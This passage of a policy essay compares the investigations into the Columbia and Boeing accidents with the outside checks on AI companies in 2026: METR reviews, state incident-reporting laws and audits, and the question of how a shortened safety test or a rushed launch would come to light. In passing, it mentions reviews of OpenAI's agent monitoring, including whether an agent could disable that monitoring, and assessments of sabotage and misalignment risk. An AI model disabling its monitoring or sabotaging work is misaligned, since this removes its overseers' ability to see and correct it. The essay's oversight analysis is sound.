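Both sets of investigators read records that the organisations hadn't chosen to publish and questioned people who hadn't come forward. A House committee can issue subpoenas if a company refuses its requests. The Columbia board was examining a government agency, so it didn't have to deal with a private company's trade secrets. Both inquiries also had dated schedules, which showed whether a target stayed fixed as work fell behind. Only the Boeing inquiry had a staff survey, but the Columbia board's documents were good enough that it didn't need one.

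Boeing, like NASA, had a gap between managers and staff. An expert panel later examined the company's safety culture, reading more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys and conducting over 250 interviews. Its report, published by the FAA, described a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else.

NASA workers told the board that the agency praised people for finding spare days in the schedule, and that nobody wanted to be the one to say a date was impossible. A manager who hears only about the spare days may sincerely believe there is no pressure. For the same reason, an AI executive's denial that anyone cut corners is weak evidence unless the executive has checked with the testers.

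Both inquiries followed disasters, however, and hindsight affects how people read the evidence. Once we know that foam destroyed Columbia, the decision to class an earlier foam loss as an "action" looks reckless, though it may have seemed routine at the time. In a report carried by SpaceRef, members of a group that later reviewed NASA's return to flight admitted that hindsight "permeates these observations". Hindsight can affect which emails an investigator considers important, even though it can't have changed the wording of an email from 2002.

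Disasters also determine which organisations get investigated. Many other organisations may have had a fixed date, tired staff and worried engineers without any accident, so we can't work out from the NASA and Boeing cases how often schedule pressure ends in disaster.

### What exists for AI companies in late 2026

The main outside checks on AI companies are state laws and reviewers the companies invite in. Neither is designed to record how long a test was supposed to take or why a company chose a launch date.

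The best-placed reviewers are at METR, which tested GPT-4o after its launch. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic sabotage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a broader pilot on the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies, in which four companies were taking part by early 2026.

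That summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent an employee to examine OpenAI's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe having three weeks of access to the company's code and internal documentation and interviewing about a dozen researchers and engineers. Of these reviews, this one came closest to the Columbia board's methods. But its purpose was to investigate how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable the monitoring, not to ask about launches.

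The October review of Anthropic was more limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". After reading examples in that version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

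Access to unpublished material therefore changed what the reviewers thought, as it did at NASA. But Anthropic had written the only document they used. It also had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents arguments about whether the company's models have hidden abilities, how likely they are to be misaligned and whether its safeguards would limit the harm. Reviewers can assess those arguments without learning whether anyone cut a test short. The report's section on how Anthropic reviews models before using them internally would be a natural place to disclose a shortened check. But a general description of the process wouldn't reveal one.

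State laws focus on incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A hurried test isn't itself an incident. Officials might learn of one if a model later caused harm and they asked how the company had tested it, but they would be investigating with hindsight, as the Columbia board was.

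Illinois may get closer, because its law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor should notice if a required test is missing, but could easily overlook that a test was shortened unless they ask for the original plan. The audit probably won't cover why a company chose its launch date, because a company can follow its framework and still choose a date to beat a rival.

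The most promising route is the employee-like access that Anthropic promised outside evaluators in September. The October reviewers had agreed their terms before Anthropic set out its new arrangements, and didn't have that access. An evaluator who did could look up when a test was due to finish, when it actually finished and who moved the launch. The terms of the review would determine whether the public learned the answer. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and kept the right to redact it. Under those terms, Anthropic could keep the reason for a launch date out of print, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it.
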